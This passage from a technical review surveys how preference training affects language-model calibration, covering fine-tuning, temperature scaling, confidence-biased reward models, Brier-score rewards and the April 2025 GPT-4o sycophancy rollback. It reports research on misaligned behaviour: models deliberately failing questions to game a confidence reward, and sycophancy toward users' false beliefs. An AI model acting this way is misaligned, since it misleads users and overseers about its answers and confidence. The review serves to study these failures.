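A model can easily be perfectly calibrated but useless. If correct answers are spread evenly over four options, a model that gives every option 25% is perfectly calibrated but right only a quarter of the time. Xiao and colleagues therefore define a target model, π*, as the most accurate of all the perfectly calibrated models that a given kind of network can represent. Its accuracy, ACC(π*), is the threshold in their theory. A model below the threshold can in principle become perfectly calibrated without losing accuracy, but one above it must lose some, because no perfectly calibrated model of that kind is more accurate than π*.

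They also prove that, for any level of accuracy, some model has a calibration error of at most

2 · |ACC(π*) − ACC(π)|

If the threshold is 60%, this limit is 20 points for a model with 50% accuracy, 10 points at 55%, zero at 60% and 20 points at 70%. The proof changes the target model's answers on just enough questions to reach the required accuracy, so going from 60% to 50% means changing 10% of them. On each changed question, some options lose at most 1 in total probability and the others gain at most 1, so the total difference is at most 2, and the average over all questions is at most 0.20. The paper's measure of error also averages over the options, so with four options the same proof gives a limit of 5 points.

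The result shows that a well-calibrated model exists at each accuracy, but other models with the same accuracy may be poorly calibrated. For example, a model that is always certain but right on only 60% of questions is overconfident by 40 percentage points, even though the limit at that accuracy is zero. Xiao and colleagues regard such models as poorly trained and expect fine-tuning to bring them within the limit.

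A more serious problem is the assumption that a policy can represent any probability distribution. If it could, the most accurate calibrated model would know every answer and be certain of it, so the threshold would be 100% and no model could be above it. A threshold of 60% makes sense only if the network can't represent some distributions, which contradicts the assumption. The researchers also acknowledge that nobody knows how to determine the threshold for a real transformer. They infer whether a model is above or below it from the effects of fine-tuning, so the theory describes their results more than it predicts them.

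### Training on questions with known answers

The method, calibration-aware fine-tuning, trains the chat model on multiple-choice questions with labelled answers. In the lighter version, the loss is −log π(y|x), where y is the letter of the correct option. The heavier version also trains the model to predict the text of the question. This raises accuracy but leaves the model overconfident, so the researchers add a calibration term with a weight λ:

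loss = fine-tuning loss + λ · calibration loss

The calibration loss needs a target for each question, which the program computes again in every pass through the data:

1. It sorts the training questions into groups by the model's confidence in its chosen option.
2. It calculates the model's accuracy in each group.
3. It makes that accuracy the target for the chosen option and divides the remaining probability among the other options.
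4. It trains the model to reduce the squared difference between its probabilities and these targets, together with the fine-tuning loss.

Suppose the model's average confidence in one group is 95%, but it is right 70% of the time. The target for each chosen option in that group is then 70%, and the other options share the remaining 30%.

In the lighter version, Xiao and colleagues found that this term made little difference and reported results with λ = 0, so their best calibration results come from ordinary supervised fine-tuning on exam questions. This training uses a proper loss, which should improve calibration on similar questions unless the model memorises the answers.

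In the heavier version, the researchers varied λ:

| λ | Tulu 3 8B, ECE | Tulu 3 8B, accuracy | Vicuna 7B, ECE | Vicuna 7B, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.8% | 89.6% | 12.2% | 83.2% |
| 0.4 | 15.4% | 84.1% | 16.2% | 73.2% |
| 1 | 9.0% | 83.4% | 4.7% | 60.2% |
| 1.8 | 1.8% | 43.7% | 10.5% | 38.8% |
| Calibration term only | 0.0% | 24.8% | 1.3% | 22.9% |

The recommended setting, λ = 1, is meant to balance accuracy and calibration. For three of the four models, however, it gave almost the same ECE as λ = 0 and lowered accuracy by 3 to 8 points. Only Vicuna became better calibrated, and its accuracy fell by 23 points. Training on the calibration term alone reduced the models to guessing.

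At λ = 0, this training on only 3,000 questions raised Vicuna's accuracy on the test questions from 43% to 83%, a surprisingly large gain. On an unfamiliar set of questions, the heavier version at λ = 1 was no more accurate than the lighter one. Much of the gain may therefore be specific to the question sources, and overlap between training and test questions could have contributed.

### Fine-tuning against a temperature

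The 3,000 training questions and 2,000 test questions came from three sources: MMLU, OpenBookQA and MedMCQA, a collection of medical entrance exam questions. For the unfamiliar domain, the researchers used ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. They compared the lighter version with a single temperature fitted to familiar questions:

| Model | Familiar: no repair | Temperature | Fine-tuning | Unfamiliar: no repair | Temperature | Fine-tuning |
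|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B | 19.5% | 11.3% | 2.4% | 12.1% | 6.8% | 6.9% |
| Vicuna 7B | 14.2% | 6.0% | 3.8% | 8.5% | 2.2% | 3.3% |
| Olmo 2 7B | 15.6% | 6.7% | 5.4% | 13.3% | 11.6% | 2.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 20.1% | 8.0% | 6.5% | 13.2% | 9.9% | 4.2% |

Fine-tuning gave a lower ECE than temperature scaling for all four models on familiar questions, but for only two of them on unfamiliar ones. It also raised accuracy, which temperature scaling cannot do, by 1 to 4 points on familiar questions and by 2 to 9 points on unfamiliar ones.

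These figures cover only the model's confidence in its chosen option. Xiao and colleagues also report class-wise ECE, which measures calibration across every option, including the rejected ones. On familiar questions, temperature scaling did better on this measure for all four models. Class-wise error matters to anyone who uses the probability of "toxic" to score every comment, including those the model labels harmless.

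The comparison also depends on the number of groups the answers are divided into. With 14 groups instead of 10, fine-tuning beat temperature scaling in five of the eight comparisons rather than six. For Olmo on unfamiliar questions, the same change lowered the ECE after temperature scaling from 11.6% to 2.7% and raised the ECE after fine-tuning from 2.3% to 5.7%. Differences of a few points between the two repairs are therefore weak evidence that one is better.

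The models mostly kept the chat skills they had gained from preference training. GPT-4 preferred the fine-tuned models' answers to those of the original chat models in 46% to 62% of cases. Scores on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, changed by less than one point. The models also remained about as good at recognising which of two responses people had preferred. These tests measure general helpfulness, and Xiao and colleagues did not test whether the models still refused harmful requests.

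### A less favourable second test

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, tested the lighter version again on the same four models. When the training and test questions came from the same sources, this version left ECE at about 24% for every model. Temperature scaling brought ECE down to between 2.2% and 5.9%.

The paper does not explain why its results differ from the earlier ones. One likely reason is more intensive training. Accuracy rose by 5 to 12 points, compared with 1 to 4 points in the earlier study, and a model that has begun to memorise its training answers becomes overconfident on new questions. The two studies also used different batch sizes and trainable adapters of different sizes. Fine-tuning for calibration evidently needs careful settings and a separate labelled set to check the outcome.

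Using a temperature also has a weakness, which appeared when Jin and colleagues fitted the repairs on Alpaca, a set of general instructions, and tested them on exam questions. They also tried a new method, CALM, which learns a temperature and a shift for each word in the model's vocabulary during fine-tuning. CALM adjusts these to spread out the model's predictions as much as possible while the rest of the model keeps fitting the training answers.

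| Model | No repair | Temperature | Calibration-aware fine-tuning | CALM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B | 17.8% | 25.1% | 17.1% | 10.5% |
| Vicuna 7B | 5.8% | 9.5% | 17.5% | 3.8% |
| Olmo 2 7B | 11.2% | 6.1% | 18.1% | 8.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 33.5% | 27.4% | 20.4% | 8.2% |

Temperature scaling worsened the calibration of two of the models. CALM had the lowest ECE for three of the models, but reduced Mistral's accuracy from 59.8% to 51.6%. When the training and test questions came from the same sources, temperature scaling beat CALM on every model. CALM also relies on the models being overconfident, because it spreads out their predictions, which would make an underconfident model's calibration worse.

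### Temperatures fitted without labels

If a temperature works best on the kind of data it was fitted to, a developer needs a new one for each task, and labelled examples may be scarce. A method from He and colleagues avoids the need for labels by matching the chat model's probabilities to those of its pre-trained version. However, items on which the two models choose different answers make the fitted temperature too high. Luo, Wang and colleagues therefore use only the items on which the models agree. On MMLU, their method reduced the ECE of a Gemma 3 chat model with 12 billion parameters from 23.7% to 8.6%. Fitting a temperature to the small labelled sets available for each subject reduced it to 9.7%.

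The pre-trained model can come from a different family. GPT-4o's pre-trained version is not public, but using the pre-trained Gemma 3 12B instead reduced GPT-4o's ECE on MedMCQA from 21.2% to 7.0%.

Calibrating a chat model only on questions where it agrees with its pre-trained version discards a lot of data. Luo, Lin and colleagues (2026) found in *SupportCal* that the median chat model chose a different answer from its pre-trained version on 28.9% of MedMCQA questions and 46.7% of MathQA questions. Their method includes these questions but gives them less weight. If the pre-trained model assigns a probability of 45% to its own choice and 36% to the chat model's, the weight starts at 36/45, or 0.8, and falls if other pre-trained models give the chat model's choice little support. Across 12 chat models, average ECE on MedMCQA was 31.9% without repair, 6.7% with a temperature fitted only to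 agreements, and 5.1% with the weighted method.

The results were much worse on a classification task, labelling the sentiment of tweets using three classes. The average ECE over six models was 16.6% with the agreement-only method and 15.1% with the weighted one. A shifted preference between the classes or poor calibration in the pre-trained models could cause this, but the paper does not separate the two.

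*Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* examines the network's layers to find the cause of the disagreements. When a Llama chat model and its pre-trained version gave the same answer, their predictions developed similarly across the layers, and only the final confidence differed. When they gave different answers, their predictions diverged sharply at an intermediate layer. The method uses this information to fit a better temperature, which lowered the Llama model's ECE from 10.8% to 2.9%. But it still produces only a single temperature, so it can't restore the answers that post-training changed.

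*BaseCal* (2026) explores another option, having the pre-trained model score the chat model's answers directly. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) tested this kind of confidence score on five Qwen3 reasoning models and found that it performed poorly compared with checking how often repeated runs agreed, so a pre-trained model is not always a good guide to the accuracy of the model fine-tuned from it.

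### What each repair can change

Suppose a chat model labels 100 comments "toxic" with 90% confidence each, but only 40 of them are toxic. Raising the temperature can lower its confidence only towards 50%, so the model remains overconfident by at least 10 points and still wrongly flags 60 harmless comments. Fine-tuning on similar labelled comments could lower the probability of "toxic" to 40%. The label would then change to "harmless", and the model would miss 40 toxic comments instead of wrongly flagging 60 harmless ones.

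Some shifts in a model's label preferences can be corrected without fine-tuning. If preference training raised the log-odds of "toxic" by 2 for every comment, subtracting 2 from each comment's log-odds restores the original labels. The developer can fit this shift and a temperature with far fewer labelled examples than retraining needs, because there are only two numbers to estimate. Fine-tuning is necessary when the error depends on the content, for example if the model overrates toxicity only in comments that contain swear words.

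*Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) compares ways to match a model's answers to a target distribution for each question. The average distance from the target was 0.22 for an unadjusted Llama model and 0.17 with one temperature for all questions. A separate temperature for each question reduced it to 0.11, but fitting that temperature requires knowing the question's target distribution. Fine-tuning reduced the distance to 0.13 on questions outside the training data.

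A third repair can change the labels a model assigns without further training. In *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025) take a weighted average of the parameters of a chat model and its pre-trained version. A blend of Llama 3.1 8B with 70% of the weight on the chat model answered 33.0% of the hard science questions in GPQA correctly, compared with 29.1% for the chat model and 31.5% for the pre-trained one. Its ECE was 6.5%, compared with 32.0% for the chat model. Finding the best blend for a task still requires some labelled examples, although an even mix worked well across several benchmarks.

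Blending also weakens the safety training. In tests by Hu and colleagues, toxicity rose as the blend moved towards the pre-trained model, although no blend was less safe than the pre-trained model. This increase matters less for a model that can output only "toxic" or "harmless" than for one that also talks to users.

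## Reward models that prefer confident answers

Many commercial chat models do not provide label probabilities, so users ask the model to state its confidence instead. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested how preference training affects this stated confidence. They gave models questions from CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, and asked for an answer and a confidence rating from 0 to 10. Before preference training, the ratings from two instruction-tuned models, Tulu 2 7B and a version of Llama 3 8B, were spread over much of the scale. After DPO (for Tulu) or PPO (for Llama), most ratings clustered near the top. The same happened on five other datasets.

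### The same answer with two ratings

Leng and colleagues suspected that reward models give higher scores to responses that state high confidence. They tested this on RewardBench, which pairs a better (chosen) response with a worse (rejected) one. They added a prompt asking for a confidence rating and attached a random rating to each response, 7 to 10 for high confidence or 0 to 3 for low. ArmoRM and the Llama 3 model in the table are separate reward models, while Tulu 2 DPO supplies an implicit reward.

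| Comparison | Response counted | ArmoRM | Llama 3 reward model | Tulu 2 DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen against rejected, no ratings | Chosen | 92% | 83% | 75% |
| Chosen with low rating against rejected with high rating | Chosen | 41% | 48% | 64% |
| Same chosen response with either rating | High rating | 97% | 97% | 60% |
| Same rejected response with either rating | High rating | 87% | 94% | 59% |

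The percentages show how often the counted response got the higher score. High confidence suits a good response, so even a sound reward model could produce the 97% in the third row. The last row is better evidence of a bias, because a high rating raised the score of a bad response. In the second row, the ratings outweighed the difference in quality so often that ArmoRM did worse than chance. Every other reward model Leng and colleagues tested had the same bias, though it was weaker without the prompt that asked for a rating.

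Even a slight bias can matter in training. The KL penalty in the Llama runs started at a weight of 0.01. At that weight, under the formula for labels, a reward 0.03 higher for "Confidence: 9" than for "Confidence: 6" would raise the log-odds of the 9 by 3 and turn an even split into 95/5.

The bias may come more from a dislike of hedging than from a liking for certainty. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), a reward model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03 and statements with expressions of certainty 0.82. In human preference data, expressions of certainty were slightly more common in the rejected texts, and annotators penalised expressions of doubt. Annotators given different instructions may reward doubt instead, as InstructGPT's labellers apparently did.

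Newer reward models still penalise expressions of uncertainty. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five, including the top-ranked model on RewardBench 2. All five scored a wrong answer higher when it was direct than when it began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". When the correct answer had this opening, the models' accuracy at telling correct from incorrect answers fell by an average of 22.6%.

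Fein and colleagues also offer a partial fix that needs no retraining. They average the reward model's last hidden states separately for hedged and direct answers, and take the difference between the two averages as the direction that represents hedging. They then remove the component along that direction from each response's hidden state before the model computes a score. After this change, the reward models favoured direct wording on questions where they ranked the answers correctly, and hedged wording where they did not.

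### Two ways to change the reward

Leng and colleagues propose two remedies. PPO-M retrains the reward model before PPO begins. Each training example has a chosen and a rejected response, both with a high and a low rating, and the loss is

−log σ(r(chosen, high) − r(chosen, low)) − log σ(r(rejected, low) − r(rejected, high))

Its first term rewards high confidence on the chosen response, and its second rewards low confidence on the rejected one. The researchers drew the examples from 12 public datasets. Where the data included quality scores, they kept only pairs with a large gap between the two scores, which removed many mathematics pairs in which both responses reached the same answer.

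Retraining lowered the Llama 3 reward model's preference for high confidence ratings on rejected responses from 94% to 38%. The preference also fell on chosen responses, from 97% to 64%, although good answers deserve high confidence. The model's accuracy on pairs without ratings hardly changed.

PPO-C leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its score during training. A program removes the rating from the response, obtains the score r̂ for the remaining text, and computes

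r = r̂ + w(r̂ − Δ)(s − 0.5)

Here s is the stated confidence rescaled to between 0 and 1, Δ is a running average of recent scores, and w sets the size of the adjustment. High confidence raises the reward only when the reward model scores the response above this average. For example, with w = 2 and Δ = 0.5, a response with r̂ = 1.0 gets a reward of 1.0 + 2 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 1.4 at a confidence of 0.9, and 1.0 − 2 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.7 at 0.2. A response with r̂ = 0 gets −0.4 at a confidence of 0.9 and 0.3 at 0.2.

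### Results on six datasets

The researchers trained Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B and tested them on mathematics, science, common sense, object counting, professional knowledge and common misconceptions. The models either answered at once or reasoned first. A control run used the same training prompts as PPO-M, a share of which asked for a confidence rating, but kept the original reward model. Averaging over the six datasets and both ways of answering gives:

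| Training | Llama: ECE | Accuracy | AUC | Mistral: ECE | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning only | 38.7% | 54.9% | 0.56 | 36.9% | 58.5% | 0.56 |
| Ordinary PPO | 35.5% | 59.2% | 0.56 | 36.9% | 59.5% | 0.55 |
| Control run | 40.3% | 58.8% | 0.52 | 37.3% | 59.6% | 0.54 |
| PPO-M | 31.5% | 60.2% | 0.56 | 29.9% | 59.6% | 0.56 |
| PPO-C | 27.1% | 59.7% | 0.56 | 32.4% | 59.7% | 0.57 |

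AUC is the chance that a randomly drawn correct answer has a higher confidence rating than a randomly drawn wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 means the ratings carry no information about which answers are right. Both remedies lowered ECE, but AUC stayed close to its value after instruction tuning. The remedies mainly lowered overall confidence, and a user still could not pick out the wrong answers by their ratings.

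On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the Llama model trained with PPO-M and allowed to reason had an expected calibration error 6.44 points lower than the control run and an accuracy 2.73 points higher. Higher accuracy reduces overconfidence even when stated confidence stays the same, and here average stated confidence fell by only about 4 points, from nearly 100% to about 96%.

Leng and colleagues write that ordinary PPO worsened calibration, but in their results expected calibration error (ECE) fell in 13 of the 24 comparisons with the instruction-tuned models. An overconfident model's ECE can fall while its confidence rises, if its accuracy rises more. If a model is overconfident at every rating, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE. That sum rose after ordinary PPO in all 24 comparisons, though never by more than 2.3 points, and in the 13 where ECE fell,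 accuracy rose by more than the sum did.

Ordinary PPO used no prompts asking for a rating, so the reward model had few ratings to favour. The control run is a better test of the proposed cause. For Llama, the sum was higher in the control run than under ordinary PPO in every comparison, by up to 10 points. In three of the 12 tests, it was exactly 100%, as it would be if the model rated every answer 10. This is good evidence that a biased reward model can make stated confidence uniform.

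The control run had little effect on Mistral. Mistral's initial KL penalty weight was five times Llama's and its learning rate was a fifth of Llama's, so training probably changed it less. Mistral also had a different reward model. Since the researchers measured only the finished models, their experiment shows a reward bias but not overoptimisation in the strict sense.

The remedies did little harm to chat ability. On MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn questions graded out of 10, Llama scored 8.00 after ordinary PPO, 8.05 after PPO-M and 7.87 after PPO-C. Raising w in PPO-C from 0.5 to 2 improved calibration but lowered the score from 8.03 to 7.87. Combining the two remedies did not improve on using either alone.

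The researchers also added the two terms of the PPO-M loss to DPO. For Mistral, average ECE fell from 36.2% with ordinary DPO to 22.4%, and AUC rose from 0.56 to 0.63, so the ratings became more informative here. However, further training with ordinary DPO on the same responses, without ratings, lowered ECE to 28.3%, so the new terms account for less than half of the improvement in ECE. A Llama model also improved on all 12 tests, but its accuracy at object counting with reasoning fell from 64.8% to 56.7%.

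### Confidence that follows the reward model

Neither remedy needs a correct answer to compare against, so both can be used for open-ended chat. But they also tie confidence to the reward model's judgement instead of the truth. If the reward model gives a wrong answer r̂ = 1.0 in the example above, PPO-C gives a reward of 1.4 for stating it with 90% confidence and 0.7 for stating it with 20%. The policy then learns to express the most confidence in the errors that the reward model scores highly. In the test without ratings, the Llama 3 reward model scored the worse response higher in 17% of pairs.

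PPO-C also compares scores across prompts, although reward-model training determines only the differences between scores for responses to the same prompt. If every response to a cooking question scores 2 points higher than the average response to other questions, the policy will learn to sound certain about cooking.

Even with a perfect reward model, the bonus would favour extreme confidence ratings over honest ones. Suppose r̂ is 1 for every correct answer and 0 for every wrong one, Δ is 0.5, and the model has a 70% chance of being right. Its average reward is 0.78 if it states 70% confidence, but 0.90 if it states 100%. The bonus is linear in s, so the average reward is always highest at a rating of 0 or 100%. With w = 2, a response with a confidence of zero receives a reward of Δ however bad it is, which weakens the incentive to improve poor answers.

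PPO-M's training examples contain only confidence ratings of 0 to 3 and 7 to 10, so the reward model can't learn from them when a 5 is appropriate. The chosen response in each example is also only the better of two, so it may still be wrong.

### Scoring confidence against known answers

When a program can check the answers, developers can replace the reward model with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, but models trained this way can still become overconfident. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) compared three ways of training a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on the same data. Supervised fine-tuning gave well-calibrated confidence, while reinforcement learning and DPO made calibration worse. In the classification tasks, each DPO pair contained the correct label and a random wrong one, so the pairs could not have reflected annotators' preference for confident answers.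 *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) also found that reinforcement learning gave 3% better accuracy than supervised fine-tuning on average, but left most confidence values close to 1.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, therefore put confidence into the reward. The model reasons, answers and states a confidence q between 0 and 1. It then earns

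correct − (q − correct)²

where "correct" is 1 or 0. The squared term is the Brier score, a long-established measure in weather forecasting. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward is

p − [p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²] = p² − (q − p)²

The expected reward is highest when the model's stated confidence, q, equals its chance of being right, p, so the reward encourages honest confidence. The expected reward is then p², which increases with p, so the model is also encouraged to give the answer most likely to be right. If that answer has a 70% chance of being right, the expected reward is 0.49 for stating 70% confidence and 0.40 for stating 100%.

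Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the relevant paragraphs so that many questions became uncertain, and then tested the model on these questions and on six other datasets:

| Training | HotpotQA: accuracy | ECE | AUC | Other datasets: accuracy | ECE | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
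| Reward for correctness | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness and Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The combined reward improved both AUC and ECE, which PPO-M and PPO-C did not. It lowered accuracy on HotpotQA by less than one point. The model's ECE on unfamiliar datasets was still large, at 0.21, and it sometimes gave high confidence to several contradictory answers to the same question.

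The balance between the two parts of the reward matters. With the Brier score alone, a 70% chance of being right earns −0.21 at best, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, call this confidence reward hacking and showed that it happens in practice. They trained Qwen2.5 3B on a similarly modified HotpotQA and measured accuracy by difficulty:

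| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness and Brier score | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness and double Brier score | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness and logarithmic score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Brier score only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Doubling the Brier penalty makes the best expected reward p(2p − 1), where p is the model's chance of answering correctly. This is negative whenever p is below one half, so a model gains by deliberately failing any question it would probably get wrong. Accuracy did fall most, in relative terms, on the hard questions, and some models answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. With the logarithmic score, the threshold rises to about 65%, and accuracy fell further. On an easier mathematics dataset, however, both rewards lowered accuracy by at most a few points, so a flawed reward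 can look safe when it is tested only on easier questions.

*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives nearly the same reward by starting from what a user wants. A cautious user wants an answer only if its chance of being right exceeds some threshold. Averaging the reward over all thresholds from 0 to 1 with equal weight gives correctness minus the Brier score. *RL-ARC* (2026) extends the method by having the model also state its confidence in its reasoning.

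A sound reward can still fail if the policy never gives low confidence ratings. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), fewer than 5% of responses stated a confidence below 0.5 before training, even when the answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning can reward only what the model writes, so it had few low ratings to reinforce. A calibration reward lowered ECE but did not improve AUC. Damani and colleagues found that AUC did rise, possibly because they started from a pre-trained model without preference training.

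For classification, these methods need texts with trusted labels. A developer who has such texts could apply the Brier reward directly to toxicity labels, since each label is either right or wrong. Where annotators disagree, the reward would train the model to predict the label recorded in the dataset.

### When stated confidence beats probabilities

An earlier and widely cited result seems to point the other way. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, found that the stated confidence of RLHF models is often better calibrated than their probabilities. They estimated the probabilities by asking each question ten times and counting how often the most common answer appeared, because many providers hide the exact values. The table gives ECE on SciQ, a set of science questions:

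| Model | Sampled probability | Stated, one guess | Stated, four guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 0.256 | 0.234 | 0.065 |
| GPT-4 | 0.219 | 0.201 | 0.056 |
| Claude 1 | 0.216 | 0.265 | 0.151 |
| Claude 2 | 0.181 | 0.204 | 0.048 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 0.266 | 0.196 | 0.105 |

With a single guess, stated confidence was only slightly better for the two OpenAI models and worse for both versions of Claude. Most of the gain came from asking for four guesses, each with a probability, and using the most probable one. Considering alternatives reduces overconfidence in people too. Reasoning before answering did not help.

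The two findings are compatible because Leng and colleagues compare stated confidence before and after preference training, while Tian and colleagues compare stated confidence with probabilities after it. Suppose training raises the ECE of stated confidence from 15% to 20% and that of label probabilities from 5% to 30%. Stated confidence is then worse calibrated than before training but still better calibrated than the label probabilities. Tian and colleagues found that RLHF generally worsened the calibration of Llama 2 70B's probabilities.

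Ten-run sampling also puts probabilities at a disadvantage, because when all ten runs agree, as they often do after sharpening, the estimate is 100% even if the true probability is lower. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) shows that the choice of measurement can change which signal looks better calibrated, even for the same answers.

A model's stated confidence can be unrelated to its probabilities, perhaps because partly separate mechanisms produce the two. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) traced inflated confidence ratings to a small set of components inside instruction-tuned models. These components raised the ratings whether or not the answer was correct, and adjusting only ten of them greatly improved calibration. Post-training may have strengthened these components, but the paper did not compare the models with their pre-trained versions.

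A model that is well calibrated on average on trivia may not give useful confidence ratings on another task. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) asked six frontier models to judge writers' ages from their writing. For five of them, stated confidence was either unrelated to whether the judgement was right or tended to be higher when the judgement was wrong. Average confidence also differed widely and consistently between models, so a rule such as "send anything below 80% to a human" would flag far more items for some models than for others, and for most of them it would not single out the errors.

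## The withdrawn ChatGPT update of April 2025 and judgements that follow the user

In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model flattered users and agreed with them too readily. Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy. It includes praising poor work and supporting bad plans. It also affects classification, because a sycophantic model may label the same item differently once the user has stated an opinion.

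### A new reward signal

OpenAI said on 29 April that it had focused too much on short-term feedback (*Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*), and gave more detail on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI trains ChatGPT models with several reward signals, covering matters such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April update combined changes to the use of feedback, memory and newer data, each of which had looked beneficial when tested separately. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

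An invented example shows how new weights can have this effect. Suppose the primary signal scores a correction 0.3 higher than an agreeing answer, and the thumbs signal scores the agreeing answer 0.5 higher. With weights of 80% and 20%, the correction's combined score is 0.14 higher. With equal weights, the agreeing answer's is 0.10 higher. Under the formula for labels, with β = 0.1 and both answers equally likely at the start, the policy would correct the user 80% of the time with the original weights and 27% with equal weights.

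OpenAI's offline evaluations generally looked good. In A/B tests, which give a new version to a small number of users and compare the results, users also seemed to like the update. But OpenAI's A/B tests rely partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same signal that training had rewarded, so they were unlikely to reveal that people were approving of bad answers.

Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none explicitly reported sycophancy, and OpenAI's launch checks did not test for it. The company released the update because the results from users were positive, and later called this the wrong decision. Willison (2025) considers the biggest mistake to be trusting automated evaluations and A/B tests over the testers' impressions.

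OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, the company could see that the model was misbehaving, and it changed the system prompt that night to limit the harm. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI promised to let behavioural problems block future launches even when A/B tests look good, to add sycophancy tests to its launch checks, and to try some updates on volunteers first.

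### Why reward models favour agreement

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for the source of sycophancy in human preference data. They took 15,000 pairs of responses from Anthropic's helpfulness data and had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as which response was more truthful or closer to the user's views. A logistic regression on these features correctly predicted people's choices for 71.3% of held-out pairs, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter reward model.

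Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the strongest predictors of people's choices, although people also tended to prefer truthful responses. No single feature changed a response's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, but training can magnify even a small effect. For example, at β = 0.1, training on a 56/44 preference turns an even split between two responses into 92/8.

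The researchers also collected 266 common misconceptions and compared three replies to a user who believes one of them: a bare correction, a correction with an explanation, and a persuasive reply that agrees with the user. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the agreeing reply above the bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored the explained correction highest, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the agreeing reply above the explained correction in 45% of cases.

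This was a demanding test, because Sharma and colleagues had used a similar reward model to pick each agreeing reply from 4,096 candidates. The 95% figure was probably also higher because the bare corrections gave no explanation. Crowd-workers without internet access tended to choose the explained correction over the agreeing reply, but did so less reliably as the misconceptions became harder.

Optimising against the Claude 2 reward model had mixed effects. The researchers measured three forms of sycophancy:

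- **Feedback sycophancy.** The model praises a text more if the user claims to like it.
- **Answer sycophancy.** The model's answer moves towards the one the user suggests.
- **Mimicry.** The model repeats a user's mistake, such as crediting a poem to the wrong poet.

Best-of-n sampling, which chose the response the reward model scored highest out of up to 32, reduced answer sycophancy and mimicry. During the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, feedback sycophancy and mimicry increased, but Sharma and colleagues report no such increase in answer sycophancy. The model was already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began, so earlier training must have contributed. Best-of-n sampling produced less sycophancy when the researchers added a request for truthful answers to the reward model's input.

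### When optimisation amplifies agreement

Mixed results are to be expected if a reward model favours agreement on some prompts and correction on others. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive the exact condition from the same solution that gives the formula for labels. For a prompt that contains a false belief, let m₁ be the average of exp(r/β) over the reference model's agreeing responses, and m₀ the same average over its correcting responses. Then

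policy's odds of agreeing = reference model's odds of agreeing · m₁/m₀

Sycophancy therefore grows when m₁ is larger than m₀. At a low β, a few responses with very high rewards can dominate these averages. Suppose every correction has a reward of 1, while 99% of agreeing responses have a reward of 0 and the other 1% have a reward of 2. A policy that initially agrees with the user half the time will agree 28% of the time after training at β = 1, but 99.5% of the time after training at β = 0.1. In this example, light optimisation reduces sycophancy and heavy optimisation increases it, which is the pattern of overoptimisation.

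To see how often real reward models favour agreement, Shapira and colleagues took many questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer and generated 64 responses to each that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. Public reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of these prompts. As n grew, best-of-n sampling made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the others.

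Their remedy subtracts β · log(m₁/m₀) from the reward of agreeing responses whenever this number is positive. In the example at β = 0.1, the penalty is 0.54, which returns the policy to the reference model's 50%. The researchers did not train a policy this way. The method needs a reliable detector of agreement with false beliefs, and a policy could learn to exploit the detector's errors.

They also conjecture that reward models become more sycophantic when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, because people with a mistaken belief tend to favour answers that share it. ChatGPT's thumbs-up ratings come from the users who wrote the prompts, whereas the crowd-workers in the study of misconceptions rated replies to other people's prompts.

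### The same item with another label

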